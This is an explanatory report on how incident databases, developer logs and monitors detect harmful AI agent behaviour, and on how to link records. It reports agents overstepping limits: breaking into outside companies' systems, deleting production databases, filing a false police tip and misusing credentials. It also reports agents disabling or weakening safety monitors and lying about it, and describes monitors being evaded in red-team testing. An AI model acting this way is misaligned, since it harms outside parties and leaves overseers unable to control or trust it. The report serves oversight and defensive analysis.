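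The missing history of the breach matters more for early warning. The editor's notes begin in "early" July and omit the file of 20 April, the agents' notes in May and the alert of 27 June. The 12 attached reports do not include OpenAI's technical report or the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. Two of the attached news articles do point to earlier trouble, but the notes mention neither. One is the New York Times story about the employees who emailed executives, and the other is a Washington Post article about staff who failed to notice for weeks what OpenAI's systems had done in the spring.

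Both databases therefore record the same breach in July but leave out what came before it. They record harm, and an unread warning appears in an entry only if an editor adds it later.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Agent Incident Registry* to record how agents fail in more detail than the general databases do. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, research papers and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needs a source that they retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it. They excluded another 52 leads without such support from the statistics.

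The registry has fields for mechanism, access and safeguards, which the general databases don't consistently record. The mechanism fields describe what triggered the event and whether the agent acted, was the target, or produced something that a person then acted on. The access fields describe the agent's capabilities, its autonomy and the part of the system involved. The safeguard fields describe any control in place and whether the agent got past it.

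Autonomy here means how independently the agent acted during the event, regardless of how the product is marketed. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Kumar and colleagues classify that agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval, but was working on a task that a user had given it.

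Some incident databases separate realised harm, in which a real party was harmed, from demonstrated capability, in which someone only showed that an attack would work. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The paper describes this as a "real-world" exploit, but one registry codes it as demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

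This distinction explains most of the registry's results:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure, with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to or by the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm, as do 81 (24%) of the 336 in which a generative AI system itself acted. Both percentages depend on how many harmless demonstrations researchers publish, so they don't measure the chance that an agent will cause harm. The largest source, a single security researcher's website, contributed 75 records to the group of 336, and none of the 75 involved realised harm. Excluding them raises the share with harm in that group from 24% to 31%.

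The mix of sources also distorts comparisons between levels of autonomy. In the group of 336, harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, whereas more than half of the records about fully autonomous systems are attacks in the wild or safety failures. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of sources. From the least to the most autonomous, the results were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear trend. Some of the underlying groups contain only one or two records, so the results do not rule out a link between autonomy and harm.

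One curator assigned or settled the original labels, and a second person checked all of them. The second person could see the original labels, so the check does not measure how often two people would agree independently. In 113 records, it is debatable who or what caused the event.

The paper and the registry also both have ties to companies with a commercial interest in security. The paper gives its authors' affiliation as Anaconda, a software company, and acknowledges that their employer sells security products for agents. The security vendor Enkrypt AI hosts the registry and claims copyright in it. The paper is careful about what the counts mean, but the website is less careful. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) suggests that users could query the data to support a claim about what accounts for "most" agent incidents in the wild, but the data could only support a claim about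 most of the incidents in the registry.

### METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller and covers only cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. It contained 44 cases on 13 June 2026, a month before the breach. Of these, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR believes most of the public cases happened during real use.

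METR chose the 18 cases from more than 100 solutions in its evaluations that it judged to be cheating, based on which looked most interesting in a quick review. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

METR scores each incident on two axes. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the behaviour. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active investigation or attempts to shut it down.

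Within each tier, Claude Opus 4.7 assigns a finer score. For overreach, it considers how hard the same action would have been for a human, and for deception, how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents come from Anthropic's documentation of Opus 4.7, so the model is scoring cases that involve itself. METR published the prompts and scores, so others can at least check them.

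The scale is useful for monitoring because it indicates what kind of oversight would have been enough. It does not measure damage, so an agent that openly deletes a customer's database could score low on both axes.

In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent combined overreach with deception, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if somebody had applied it. But the catalogue can only include incidents that somebody caught, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe ones that companies missed or did not report.

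### Manifold's ledger

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. It had 59 entries on 30 October 2026, covering incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). The median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days.

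That figure depends heavily on what counts as the first action. OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face breach 10 days after agents found a way into the company's systems, but 92 days after an agent left the first known file in Artifactory. A delay can also have a good reason. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was too long, but that the right interval depends on how long a company needs to fix the vulnerability.

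Manifold also found that companies had not fully disclosed 92% of what it calls core details, such as the model version, system prompt and reasoning settings. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. Manifold benefits commercially if customers think that AI companies tell them too little, but the pattern is plausible because Kumar and colleagues also found that most sources omit basic facts about safeguards.

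### Which events go missing

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI and record it. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. Nobody knows what share of events passes each filter, but if half of those reaching each one passed, fewer than 2 in 100 events would enter the database.

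Public incident databases favour dramatic events with English-speaking victims who complain in public. For example, the founder of PocketOS wrote a detailed post about a deletion that had stranded customers at rental counters. Quieter cases, such as an agent reading files outside its task, are the most useful for early warning, but journalists have little to report about them and companies that catch them have little reason to publish.

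Voluntary disclosure can make the most open company look like the most dangerous. Of the 24 incidents METR drew from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. This split mostly reflects which companies publish such material. The few laws that require companies to report incidents do little to correct the imbalance, because they cover few events and do not require the reports to be made public.

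Duplicates inflate the count, as with the three OECD entries for one breach. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound on harm, because so much goes unreported. That may be true of AI harm in general, but it is less safe to assume for a narrow category such as agent breaches, where one famous event can produce several entries. Analysts should merge the duplicates before treating the total as a minimum.

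Disclosure delays limit how much a public database can help the people running an agent. Agents at OpenAI were reaching the internet through Artifactory by 26 May. If OpenAI had disclosed this after the median delay of 70 days, the report would have appeared in early August, more than three weeks after the breach, so OpenAI could have learned of the problem in time only from its own records.

### Rates and failure types

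The number of records in a database is roughly the product of three quantities: how much the agents are used, how often incidents occur per unit of use, and the share of incidents that get recorded. Suppose a database lists 20 deletions by one company's agents and 5 by another's. A reader cannot tell from these counts alone whether the first company's agents are more dangerous, four times as many people use them, or the company publishes more of its failures. According to the OECD's monitor, incidents have been getting more media attention while shrinking as a share of all AI news.

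Records also vary widely in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and found 2 matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 records covered one case each, but the 2025 records covered somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total, because a few of them, including one on an OpenAI statement about its users, summarised wider patterns.

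Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate the total number of events, including those on neither list. If one list has 100 events, another has 80 and 40 appear on both, the estimated total is 100 × 80 ÷ 40, or 200. But this assumes that events are added to each list independently. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on much the same news, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Kumar and colleagues likewise warn that the duplicates they found cannot show how many events nobody disclosed.

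Databases are much better at showing which kinds of failure have already happened, because a single well-documented case is enough for that. Nine months before PocketOS lost its data, Replit's coding agent had deleted a production database. The OECD's monitor covers this in an entry dated 19 July 2025, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*. The AI Incident Database lists the same event as *Incident 1152*, where the editor points to a similar case in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, reportedly deleted a user's files. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its production systems could learn from these entries that telling the agent not to touch the data may not be enough to protect it.

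Known failure types can also expose gaps in testing. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. In each case, an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent reads. None of the registry's 92 safety failures involved an attacker, and 87 of them did real harm, so an agent could pass all of InjecAgent's tests and still delete a database on its own initiative.

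The records contain much less information about what would have prevented a failure. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources do not include how the safeguards performed. The field for the agent's access to tools is marked "unknown" in every record. If those details survive, they are in the logs of the companies that built or ran the agents.

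## Logs kept by developers and operators

The model's developer, the customer that deployed the agent, and any outside company whose systems the agent reached may each hold some of the agent's logs. Who holds a given log depends mainly on which layer of the system wrote it.

### Five layers

The model layer contains the language model's input and output text, including its written reasoning. The harness is the program around the model that turns its output into tool calls and passes the results back. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls it scaffolding and recommends logging each of its components separately, so that investigators can tell which one contributed to an incident. For instance, a coding agent might fail to fix a bug because the harness passed it only some of the error messages.

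The host is the computer or sandbox where the agent's commands run. One tool call can start a script that changes hundreds of files, but the harness may log only the command and its final output. The other two layers are the network and identity (the accounts and credentials the agent uses).

| Layer | What it logs | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, reasoning, responses | The reason the agent wrote down for an action | The developer; the customer often has only part of the reasoning |
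| Harness | Tool calls, results, filters, approvals | What the agent asked a tool to do, and whether a person approved it | Whoever runs the harness |
| Host | Programs started, files changed | What a command actually did | Whoever runs the machine |
| Network | Connections, destinations, data volumes | Whether the agent left its sandbox | Whoever runs the network, and the company at the other end |
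| Identity | Sign-ins, permissions used, new credentials | Which account made a change | The service that the agent signed in to |

A customer that runs its own agent and only rents the model holds most of these logs, but it may lack the model's full reasoning because some developers give customers only a summary. If the developer also hosts the agent, the customer may have little more than the instructions it gave, the results and the logs of the accounts it connected. Ezell and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's Operator, which worked in its own browser, so OpenAI could log what happened there. When an agent uses the customer's browser, the customer may be the only one who knows the browser's settings and permissions. The researchers suggest that developers ask for such details after an incident, as software makers commonly do after a crash.

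An identity log shows which credential was used, but not always which agent used it. At OpenAI, many agents used the same login for Artifactory, the shared software repository, so a sign-in there did not show which agent had made it. In another of OpenAI's tests, Axios reports, a model found key material left behind by earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. An identity log could show the new credential, but investigators would need the log of the earlier activity to learn where the key came from.

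### What an investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues group the possible causes of an incident into three types. System factors come from the agent's training and design. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, though the term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person. An investigator needs three kinds of information to test which causes apply.

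Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and identifiers. Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that let a crafted email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The public advisories leave out the prompts and outputs, so outsiders cannot tell whether Copilot misidentified the hidden instruction as a user's request or detected that it was malicious but followed it anyway, two failures that would need different fixes.

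Investigators also need to know the system's exact version and settings, see a log of changes, and be able to run the same system again. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI suspected that the combination caused the problem. Investigators would need a list of the changes to examine that explanation.

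The third kind is information about tools, such as their versions, permissions and state before and after the agent used them. For example, a browser agent's log that consists only of screenshots from one session would not show whether the user or the agent had accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to contain redacted logs and basic facts about the system and its tools. They do not expect companies to publish the fuller record, but want them to keep it for investigators who ask.

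Anthropic's investigation shows how much a developer can add to a log by having access to the model. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic first described the breaches as closer to operational failures, because in their reasoning the models regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation.

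For a later assessment, Anthropic re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, changed its behaviour little when the signs that the systems were real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the breaches partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, and regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it wrote. The original transcripts were the same for both analyses, so an outside investigator who had only those could easily have stopped at the first explanation.

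### How much of the activity anyone examines

A company can log everything but review very little of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Reviewing a random sample of runs is a good way to estimate how common a behaviour is, but it often misses rare events. A company that reviews a random 10% of its runs (a hypothetical figure, not Anthropic's) has a 90% chance of missing an incident confined to one run. If the same misbehaviour occurs in four runs, the chance of reviewing at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Of the four breaches Anthropic eventually found, three were confined to a single run each and the other involved four runs.

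OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covers a far larger share of the activity it is meant to watch. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion and assigns it a category and a severity level. That is fast enough to stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but too slow to prevent damage like that at PocketOS, where an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds. A review that waits for a long run to end could also come a day after the harm, since each of the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. OpenAI's evaluations in July ran without chain-of-thought monitors, so the good coverage of coding agents did not help there.

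METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises findings, first published in its Frontier Risk Report, from a comparison of practice at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' internal models and non-public information. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. METR judged it plausible that agents inside the companies had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation. Detection therefore depends largely on whether anything prompts the company to investigate.

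One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors by playing a misbehaving AI, and defeated them with modest effort. METR believes the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. AI agents normally plan in writing, which a monitor can read, so METR concluded in the first half of 2026 that it would be very hard for the models available then to defeat the monitors. That conclusion may not hold for more capable models.

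Monitoring coverage can also shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Existing monitors do not capture the activity that follows such launches.

Companies sometimes monitor the wrong data. The essay *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes several failures from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In one experiment, a group of Claude agents shared a notebook while an automated system scored their work. One agent had misgivings about the research, decided to stop looking for new techniques, and wrote this in the notebook. Other agents followed its example. The scores stayed normal, and three days passed before someone noticed the slow progress and opened the notebook. In another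 case, an agent not covered by the company's offline monitoring deleted many tasks, and the team could not determine why because the logs were missing.

Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. For evaluations, it has added a real-time classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape the test environment and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

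### A classifier that was off for eleven months

Anthropic pays contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier meant to catch requests related to biological weapons did not run on the platforms they used. This affected 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and about 50,000 people took part, according to the essay on the Risk Report. The case concerns conversations, not agents, but the same fault could affect any monitor.

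The essay traces the gap to a setting intended for internal testing. Turning off the blocking also turned off the classifier's labels, which reviewers would have used to find suspicious conversations. A dangerous request would have gone through without being flagged, so anyone counting flags could not have distinguished this period from eleven months of harmless conversations.

During this period, in February 2026, Anthropic published an earlier Risk Report that lists real-time classifiers and offline monitoring among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Those protections were in place elsewhere, but not on the contractor platforms. Anthropic had left these platforms out of its risk assessment, so it had no particular reason to check them when writing the report.

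A company can judge roughly how suspicious an absence of flags is if it knows how often a working monitor raises false alarms. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless exchange in a million. Over 133 million exchanges, it would produce about 133 flags, so a count of zero would almost prove that it was off. Over 100,000 exchanges, the expected number is 0.1, and a working monitor would raise no flags about 90% of the time. Counting flags on a small system therefore reveals almost nothing about whether the monitor works. The essay recommends checking more directly by feeding the monitor a known violation at regular intervals and confirming that it responds. It also recommends that logging continue when someone switches off blocking.

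Anthropic could partly repair the gap in monitoring because it had kept the conversations. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over them, and staff read 62 that the model had marked as high-risk and that did not come from deliberate testing. They found no case in which the answers had given an attacker usable help. This is reassuring, but it depends on one model's search having found the dangerous conversations. A real attacker would still have had up to eleven months before anyone looked.

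### What later searches found

Anthropic began reviewing old evaluation transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. It used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found the three breaches it disclosed on 30 July, the earliest from April. The search missed a set of transcripts from other evaluation runs with internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate. They found a fourth breach, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January.

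Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. In the first stage, software looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then read the 9.2 million transcripts it selected, just under 2% of the total. The search found the four known breaches again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known breaches is a useful test of the method, but only for similar cases. The first stage would have excluded any harmful act that left no sign of internet access in the transcript.

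On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The model was part of an automated process that generated and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police had the tip in their records, but a spam filter had caught it, and they had no reason to connect it with an AI company.

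The instructions forbade the model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. A search for broken rules might therefore have missed the tip. Anthropic said that this and the other incidents in the same report had minimal real-world impact. *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) mentions another case, in which an Anthropic agent filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them.

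| Event | Date (2026) | Found | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months |
| Earliest of the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July | April | July | About 3 months |
| Attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | By 28 September | At most 123 and 111 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

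The Canadian case comes from Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) says Transluce could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, though they resembled activity it had attributed to the company's agents. The attempts apparently failed.

OpenAI has been running a similar search, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called an "extensive and ongoing review" of how its agents used the internet during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had taken public information in unexpected ways from two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and from the Census Bureau. It found no use of the commission's credentials and no access to non-public information there.

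On the same day, Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Transluce worked partly from traces on the open web, which suggests that outsiders can sometimes find an agent's activity without the developer's logs.

No firm total has emerged from OpenAI's review. Anderson, in *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, counts six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) reports that OpenAI also apologised that month because one of its agents had hacked an Australian health data portal. The agent accessed private data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

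Anthropic began its search in July in response to an outside event, and the fourth breach was found during preparation for an outside investigation. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. This criticism seems fair for the systems Anthropic had at the time.

Anthropic has tested its current monitors on these incidents and reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour. The cyber classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main breaches. However, new monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they treated the mistaken reasoning as correct. Monitors tend to do well on incidents their developers have already studied, so this failure is more informative than the successes. It is also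 a good reason to monitor network activity alongside reasoning, since network activity shows a connection to a real company's server whatever the model has written about it.

### Copies that the agent cannot reach

Investigators of the Hugging Face breach found some transcripts in which agents had disguised their actions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety alerts during two coding jobs, as Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*.

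OpenAI does not yet know whether those agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to avoid monitoring. In either case, the only record of an agent's actions is unreliable if the agent can change it. Operators should therefore copy each log entry, as soon as the software writes it, to a separate system for which the agent has no credentials. The agent should also have no access to the settings that control this copying.

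A network gateway running on a separate machine can log an agent's network access using software that the agent does not control. The US agencies' October guidance recommends that operators route any network access their agents need through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

A protected copy preserves any false statements the agent wrote, so investigators still have to compare the agent's account with what the host, the network and outside services logged. It also omits anything that nobody recorded. Wijk and colleagues note that their data on the Hugging Face breach lacked a small fraction of the related communication and activity.

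### Privacy and the cost of keeping logs

A company that keeps its logs longer can search further back, but it also holds more private information. An agent's log may include the user's emails, files, purchases and account details. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default.

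Every delay in the table above is longer than 30 days. The events that Anthropic found came from its own tests, and it still had the transcripts. If a customer's agent had done the same things under the 30-day default, the developer would probably have deleted its copy before anyone looked. The two-year limit would not have helped, because it applies only to violations the company has detected.

Users have good reasons to object to longer storage, however, because a company's staff may read whatever it stores for safety, and a court may demand it. *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations* (Al-Sibai) describes how OpenAI scans messages for threats to other people, passes some to human reviewers and may refer the most serious to the police. News publishers suing OpenAI have also sought access to large numbers of ChatGPT logs, which OpenAI resisted on privacy grounds.

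These objections are weaker for training and evaluation, which usually involve no customer's private data. The January breach went unnoticed for seven months, so developers should keep full logs of such runs for at least a year. Access to these logs still needs to be restricted. During one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company, and the log of a run like that may contain the data.

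Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs of customers' agents for a short default period, and longer if an investigation requires it. They would also allow longer storage from the start where an incident is more likely or would be more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases or helps with financial decisions.

A developer could also store destinations, times, tool names and credential identifiers for a year or more and delete the text of conversations much sooner. The first stage of Anthropic's large search ruled out 98% of the transcripts using little more than network addresses. The remaining record can still reveal private matters, since a list of the websites an agent visited for someone may include a clinic's or a lawyer's. Without the text, investigators may be able to establish that an agent submitted a form to a police website but not what it wrote.

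## Linking records of the same behaviour

A single event can leave traces in the logs of several companies, and the same behaviour can appear months apart in records that different teams wrote for different reasons. Linking these records involves three tasks. Merging combines duplicate reports of one event. Grouping marks separate events as examples of the same behaviour without merging them. Joining combines different organisations' evidence about one event.

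The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran tests in July 2026 that would require all three. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. (The institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the figures are not a failure rate for deployed agents.)

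An analyst would merge the news reports about these tests and group the 10 runs. To reconstruct the attempt on the open-source project, the analyst would also link the messages the maintainer received to the institute's transcripts. The tests could count as one episode, 10 runs or 19 actions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an unsolved question. A database can let analysts count either way by keeping one record per action and giving related records a shared label.

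Merging duplicate records can greatly reduce a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained. Official reporting systems have duplicates too. The US road safety regulator can receive several reports of one crash involving an automated vehicle, because more than one company may report it and a company may file again when it learns more.

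### From common fields to a confirmed link

Linking depends on what people write down at the start. Each record needs its own identifier and the same basic fields: the time, the affected service, the account and credential, the model version, the run, and who or what noticed the problem. Sidhu and colleagues propose that the recipient of a report assign it an ID and that the reporter quote this ID in every follow-up, so that updates aren't mistaken for new events.

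The records should include both automated alerts and what staff notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Linking records requires converting their times to a single time zone. OpenAI's agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, which was still the afternoon of 7 July in California. Which date a record gives also matters. The European Commission's draft reporting form asks when an incident started, when someone detected it and when it ended, but does not define these dates. The "end" could be the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. Software could then search for matching records within minutes of a logged time but within weeks of an estimate such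 as "late May".

The next step is exact matching, in which software looks for records that share an account, credential, service or model version. This is fast and easy to check, but some matches are much stronger evidence than others. Records that involve the same stolen password probably belong together, while those that share only a model version may be unrelated, because thousands of agents can run on one model. OpenAI's shared Artifactory login would also have matched many unrelated runs. Public records often lack these details, and for most of the incidents that IT Brew describes, they omit the exact model version.

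When records share no such key, software can compare their descriptions. A simple program counts the words they have in common. A language model can compare meanings, so it might match "notes left in a package repository" with "an improvised message board" as descriptions of the same thing.

Comparing every record with every other produces many false links, even with an accurate program. A thousand records form 499,500 pairs. Suppose 200 of those pairs describe the same behaviour, and the program finds 180 of them but also wrongly links 0.1% of the unrelated pairs. It would propose about 500 false links, so nearly three-quarters of its proposed links would be wrong. Analysts can reduce the number of false links by comparing only records that share something, such as the same month or service, but they will miss any links between records that don't.

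A person should confirm each proposed link by reading both records and, where possible, the logs behind them, though sometimes the evidence won't be enough to decide. Reviewers should write down their reasons and keep the original records so that a colleague can undo a wrong link.

### False merges and missed links

A false merge combines records of unrelated events. The event count is then too low, and staff may close a case because they have fixed a different problem. The error can also spread. If record A is linked to B and B to C, software that groups all linked records will combine A and C even if nobody has compared them.

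When records of the same behaviour are not linked, duplicates inflate the total, and a behaviour that has occurred four times looks like four unrelated oddities, none serious enough to stop a run.

Whether a link is correct depends on whether the task is to merge records of the same event or to group events that involve the same behaviour. OpenAI has no evidence that the repository its agents created on Hugging Face on 26 May was connected to the July breach, and says that the activity came from an unrelated workload. Merging the two events would therefore be a mistake on the current evidence, but grouping them would be right because in both cases agents used other people's credentials to write to an outside company's platform.

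A looser matching rule finds more of the true links but also more false ones. For early warning, it is usually better to show investigators the weak matches as suggestions, because rejecting a bad suggestion takes a few minutes, whereas a missed link may mean nobody notices the pattern until after the harm. Weak matches should not go into the statistics until someone has confirmed them.

### Four signals at OpenAI

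Staff or monitoring tools at OpenAI detected signs of trouble with Artifactory, its software repository, four times before the company learned of its role in the Hugging Face breach. The table below is reconstructed from OpenAI's technical report and does not show how OpenAI files such records, which it has not published.

| Signal (2026) | Filed by alert type | Filed by affected service | When staff could have filled in the service |
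|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Policy breach | Artifactory | Not stated, but the message board that the team observed was in Artifactory |
| 27 June | Port sweep | Artifactory | After responders traced the activity |
| 5 July | Outage | Artifactory | Immediately |
| 19 July | Unusual identity calls | Artifactory | Immediately, because the calls involved Artifactory roles |

The four signals look unrelated when filed by alert type and could easily go to four different teams, but they form one series when filed by affected service. A responder who searched for Artifactory on 27 June could have learned that agents had used it a month earlier to exchange messages and get online. By 5 July, six days before agents broke into Hugging Face, there would have been three records, and the third might have looked less like a software fault and more like the latest attempt by agents to use the repository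 for something else.

Several other keys would have worked less well. The name of the evaluation, ExploitGym, connects the alerts of 27 June and 19 July but not the observation in May, when the agents were in training. Linking by security flaw would also miss connections, because the agents exploited different flaws at different times. Linking by model would miss some of the activity on 19 July, which came from agents running on another model.

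Even linking records by service works only if they name the service consistently. OpenAI brought a rebuilt version of Artifactory online on 6 July, so a field identifying the installation would have separated the last signal from the other three. Records therefore need one field for the service and another for the installation.

Artifactory was a less obvious search term in June than it is now. Many research workloads used the repository, so a search for it would probably also have returned ordinary faults and maintenance requests. Limiting the search to problems caused by agents would have shortened the list, but it would have included the 27 June alert only if someone had added Artifactory to the alert's record after tracing the port sweep. The May observation is the weakest part of the reconstruction because OpenAI has not said whether the team filed a record of it.

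### The match of 20 July

OpenAI and Hugging Face matched details that each had found separately and discovered that they were investigating the same event. After the 19 July alert, OpenAI's security team examined a file that agents from an earlier ExploitGym run had stored with an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led the team to a single account there, where the agents had been keeping material for their attacks.

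Responders found credentials for Hugging Face among the files preserved from that account. They contacted the company on 20 July, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to its own breach. It also reported that its investigators had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1.

The credentials, account and hostname all matched, which was very unlikely to be a coincidence. The hostname match is the hardest to explain as a coincidence because the hostname belonged to a server inside OpenAI. Two attackers can obtain the same credentials, and OpenAI describes that match as making a common incident possible. The account match was also inconclusive, because the agents had got into the account with a login that had leaked online and that anyone could have used.

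Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July had already blamed AI agents, but that resemblance did not lead OpenAI to the connection. The two companies found it on the day they compared specific details. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the hostname, or whether an outsider could have told whose server it was.

### What classification schemes add

A classification scheme gives records a common vocabulary, which helps to group events that share no account, credential or service. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish schemes that classify the cause of an incident from those that classify the harm, and consider it useful for a database to include both. Categories of harm are of little use for early warning, because a warning may come before any harm. Schemes also become outdated, and most of today's incidents would fall under "other" in a scheme based on the technology of ten years ago.

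OpenAI concedes that its agents' behaviour did not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is now developing rules for specific behaviours, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. A rule on unauthorised coordination would fit both the May observation and the findings of 27 June, so it could have connected them even if neither record had named Artifactory.

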